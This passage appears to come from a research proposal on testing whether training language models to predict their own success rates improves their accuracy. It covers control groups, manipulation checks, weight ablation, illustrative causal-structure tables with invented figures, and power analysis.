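|---|---|---|
| **Predicts its twin's pass rates** | Comparison group | Task training |
| **Predicts its own pass rates** | Awareness training | Both |

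The predictions would be about the invented operations, while the solutions would be to ordinary mathematics problems. Awareness training could then teach the model very little mathematics, because its only feedback would be how accurate its predictions were. Rewarding the other models for neat layout would give them as much reinforcement learning without rewarding correctness.

Another group would predict shuffled targets, which are pass rates from other, randomly chosen problems. These models would produce the same kind of output for the same kind of reward but would have no real pattern to learn, so their best strategy would be to give the same number every time. Once all eight predictions for a problem matched, the model would learn nothing more from them. Shuffling therefore controls for the format and the extra computing better than it controls for learning. Comparing this group with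 the one that predicts its twin's results would show whether learning to predict any model's results is useful.

Some evidence suggests that predicting oneself and predicting another model can be different tasks. Moran and Whiting cite a study by Binder and colleagues in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers did. Moran and Whiting's own results suggest that experiments could use ordinary questions on which models disagree instead of invented operations. On their SQuAD benchmark, the models' shared view of which questions were hard correlated with actual difficulty at 0.59, but at only 0.23 for the questions on which models differed, so general impressions of difficulty would help less there.

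#### Checking what the training changed

The manipulation check would measure type-2 sensitivity on operations that weren't in the prediction training, because a model could do well on the trained operations by memorising which ones had received high predictions. The check should also use a different form of self-assessment, such as choosing which of two questions to attempt.

Researchers would need to measure sensitivity again on every task where they measured accuracy, because self-knowledge about invented operations may not extend to law or programming. If it doesn't, researchers couldn't tell from unchanged accuracy in those subjects whether self-knowledge would help.

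They should also check for changes they didn't intend. *Making inferential leaps*, a later psychology paper that draws on Eronen's argument, cites a review by Chester and Lasko that found most of the manipulations it examined were either unvalidated or validated only with measures that ought to agree with them. Measures of that kind can show that awareness rose, but not that nothing else did. Here, the obvious things to measure as well are answer length, willingness to answer, and accuracy on the invented operations.

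If some training runs fail the check, the main analysis should still include them. Self-knowledge might rise only in runs that were going well for other reasons, so dropping the failed runs would undo the random assignment and could make awareness look useful when it wasn't.

### Letting the model use its self-knowledge

In *AI Awareness*, Li and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a subsystem that monitors its operation and reports errors but can't change what the car does. A language model is in a similar position when it has to answer each question only once and without help.

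The experiment should therefore test accuracy in four conditions on tasks unrelated to the training. In the first, the model must answer every question. In the other three, it can abstain on some questions, ask for help on some, or spend more effort on some, with one option per condition. Every model should get the same allowance of abstentions, help or extra effort, because a model that asked for help more often would otherwise score higher even if its self-knowledge were no better.

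Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and may pass 20 to a helper who is always right. If it chose those 20 at random, they would include on average 8 it would have got wrong, and the total correct would be 68. If its self-knowledge let it include 14 such questions, the total would be 74. The comparison models would have the same limit of 20, so only the choice of questions could produce the difference.

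Researchers can also test whether self-knowledge improves accuracy by leading the model to check its answers. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) explains the logic with an example in which *s* affects *u* and *u* affects *t*. Changing *s* also changes *u* and *t*, changing *u* also changes *t* but not *s*, and changing *t* changes neither *s* nor *u*. If self-knowledge leads to checking and checking leads to accuracy, awareness training should raise all three. An instruction to check every answer should raise accuracy but not self-knowledge, and giving the model some of the answers should raise only accuracy.

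### What each causal structure predicts

The figures below are invented. Each cell gives accuracy followed by an awareness score, both out of 100. For the first three structures, the awareness and accuracy tests share no content. For overlap, the table shows results from tests that share content and from tests rebuilt to share none.

| Causal structure | Comparison group | Awareness training | Task training | Both |
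|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness raises performance | 50 / 40 | 54 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 64 / 60 |
| Task training raises awareness | 50 / 40 | 50 / 60 | 60 / 50 | 60 / 70 |
| A common cause raises both | 50 / 40 | 50 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 60 |
| The measures overlap, tests with shared content | 50 / 40 | 54 / 60 | 60 / 50 | 64 / 70 |
| The measures overlap, rebuilt tests | 50 / 40 | 50 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 60 |

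Overlap looks just like causation in both directions when the tests share content, and like a common cause when they don't. The next table shows how to tell each pair of structures apart.

| Pair of structures | Comparison that separates them |
|---|---|
| Awareness raises performance, or task training raises awareness | Accuracy after awareness training (54 or 50) and awareness after task training (40 or 50) |
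| Awareness raises performance, or a common cause | Accuracy after awareness training (54 or 50) |
| Task training raises awareness, or a common cause | Awareness after task training (50 or 40) |
| Awareness raises performance, or overlap | Accuracy after awareness training on rebuilt tests (54 or 50) |
| Task training raises awareness, or overlap | Awareness after task training on rebuilt tests (50 or 40) |
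| A common cause, or overlap | Correlation across existing models on rebuilt tests, which remains with a common cause and disappears with overlap |

If awareness and capability have a common cause, training one would not change the score on the other, so the experiment can support this explanation only by ruling out the alternatives. For direct evidence, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same data and test whether both scores rise with size.

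Causation could also run in both directions, as it would if awareness training raised accuracy from 50 to 52 and task training raised awareness from 40 to 43. The sizes of these effects would help show how much of the correlation each direction accounts for.

The group with both kinds of training shows whether self-knowledge makes learning more effective. Suppose awareness training alone leaves accuracy at 50% and task training alone raises it to 60%, but the two together raise it to 66%. Awareness training then adds 6 points, but only in models that are also trained on the task. A study without task training would not detect this benefit.

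#### The reverse arm

The task-training group tests whether skill produces self-knowledge. The test is fair only if the group's accuracy rises substantially, which didn't happen in the ESMA experiment. The test should also include tasks on which the model makes different kinds of error, since it might learn to recognise arithmetic slips but not misread questions.

*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* reports that models trained with plain GRPO consistently predicted a pass rate above 0.8, although their actual rate stayed much lower. Training on mathematics evidently didn't correct their overconfidence. But this result concerns only calibration, so type-2 sensitivity remains an open question.

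### Removing self-knowledge and putting it back

Researchers could store what the model learns in awareness training in a separate set of added weights, then switch those weights off after training. They would do the same for the models that predicted their twin's results, to measure how much switching off any such weights harms performance.

As another example, suppose accuracy falls from 64% to 61% when researchers switch off the weights for self-prediction, and from 60% to 59% when they switch off those for predicting the twin. Of the 3 points lost in the first case, 1 is probably due to general damage. The model probably lost the other 2 because it had been using its self-knowledge while answering. Awareness training had added 4 points, so the remaining 2 probably came from an effect on learning that persists without the self-knowledge.

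With the weights still off, the prompt could state the chance of success that the intact model had predicted for each question. This would be a better test than switching the weights back on, which would only recreate the earlier model. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that information would be a good explanation for the earlier fall. A second prompt would give the same predictions shuffled between questions, to check whether any mention of the chance of success makes the model work more carefully.

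This arm is informative only if the model, unlike Phua's agents, can use its self-knowledge when it answers.

### Random seeds and a fixed analysis

Each group needs several training runs with different random seeds. Suppose accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the smallest effect worth detecting is also 2 points. With *n* runs in each of the four groups, the standard error of the average effect of awareness training is 2/√*n*. The effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, so each group needs about 8 runs.

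Testing whether awareness training helps more when combined with task training takes more runs. The standard error of that difference is twice as large, so detecting a 2-point difference takes four times as many runs, or about 32 per group. Kim and colleagues didn't report repeated training, so a pilot would show whether 2 points is a realistic estimate of the variation between runs.

Before the main experiment, the team should publish its analysis plan, including the main accuracy test, the training settings and the rules for excluding data. The settings matter because a small change to MAPR's reward removed most of the gain in one model. A team that tried several rewards and reported only the best could mistake chance for an effect of awareness. The plan should also state how much sensitivity must rise before the team will treat unchanged accuracy as evidence against a benefit.

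### What the design cannot settle

Training dozens of models is practical mainly with small ones, but self-knowledge may become useful only in larger models. For example, an agent on a multi-day project might benefit greatly from knowing when to ask for help, but a small model couldn't do the project. Researchers could repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the effect grows. But even a clear trend among small models might not continue in larger ones, as the conflicting results on evaluation awareness and model size show.

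The design also can't settle the question if awareness is defined to include success. Meertens and colleagues, for example, define awareness as an ability to succeed. Suppose awareness training raised type-2 sensitivity but left accuracy unchanged, even when the model could ask for help. Under their definition, one could say that the training hadn't made the model more aware. If accuracy had risen, the rise could itself count as part of the model's awareness. The experiment can show whether type-2 sensitivity affects accuracy, but not which of the two should be called awareness.
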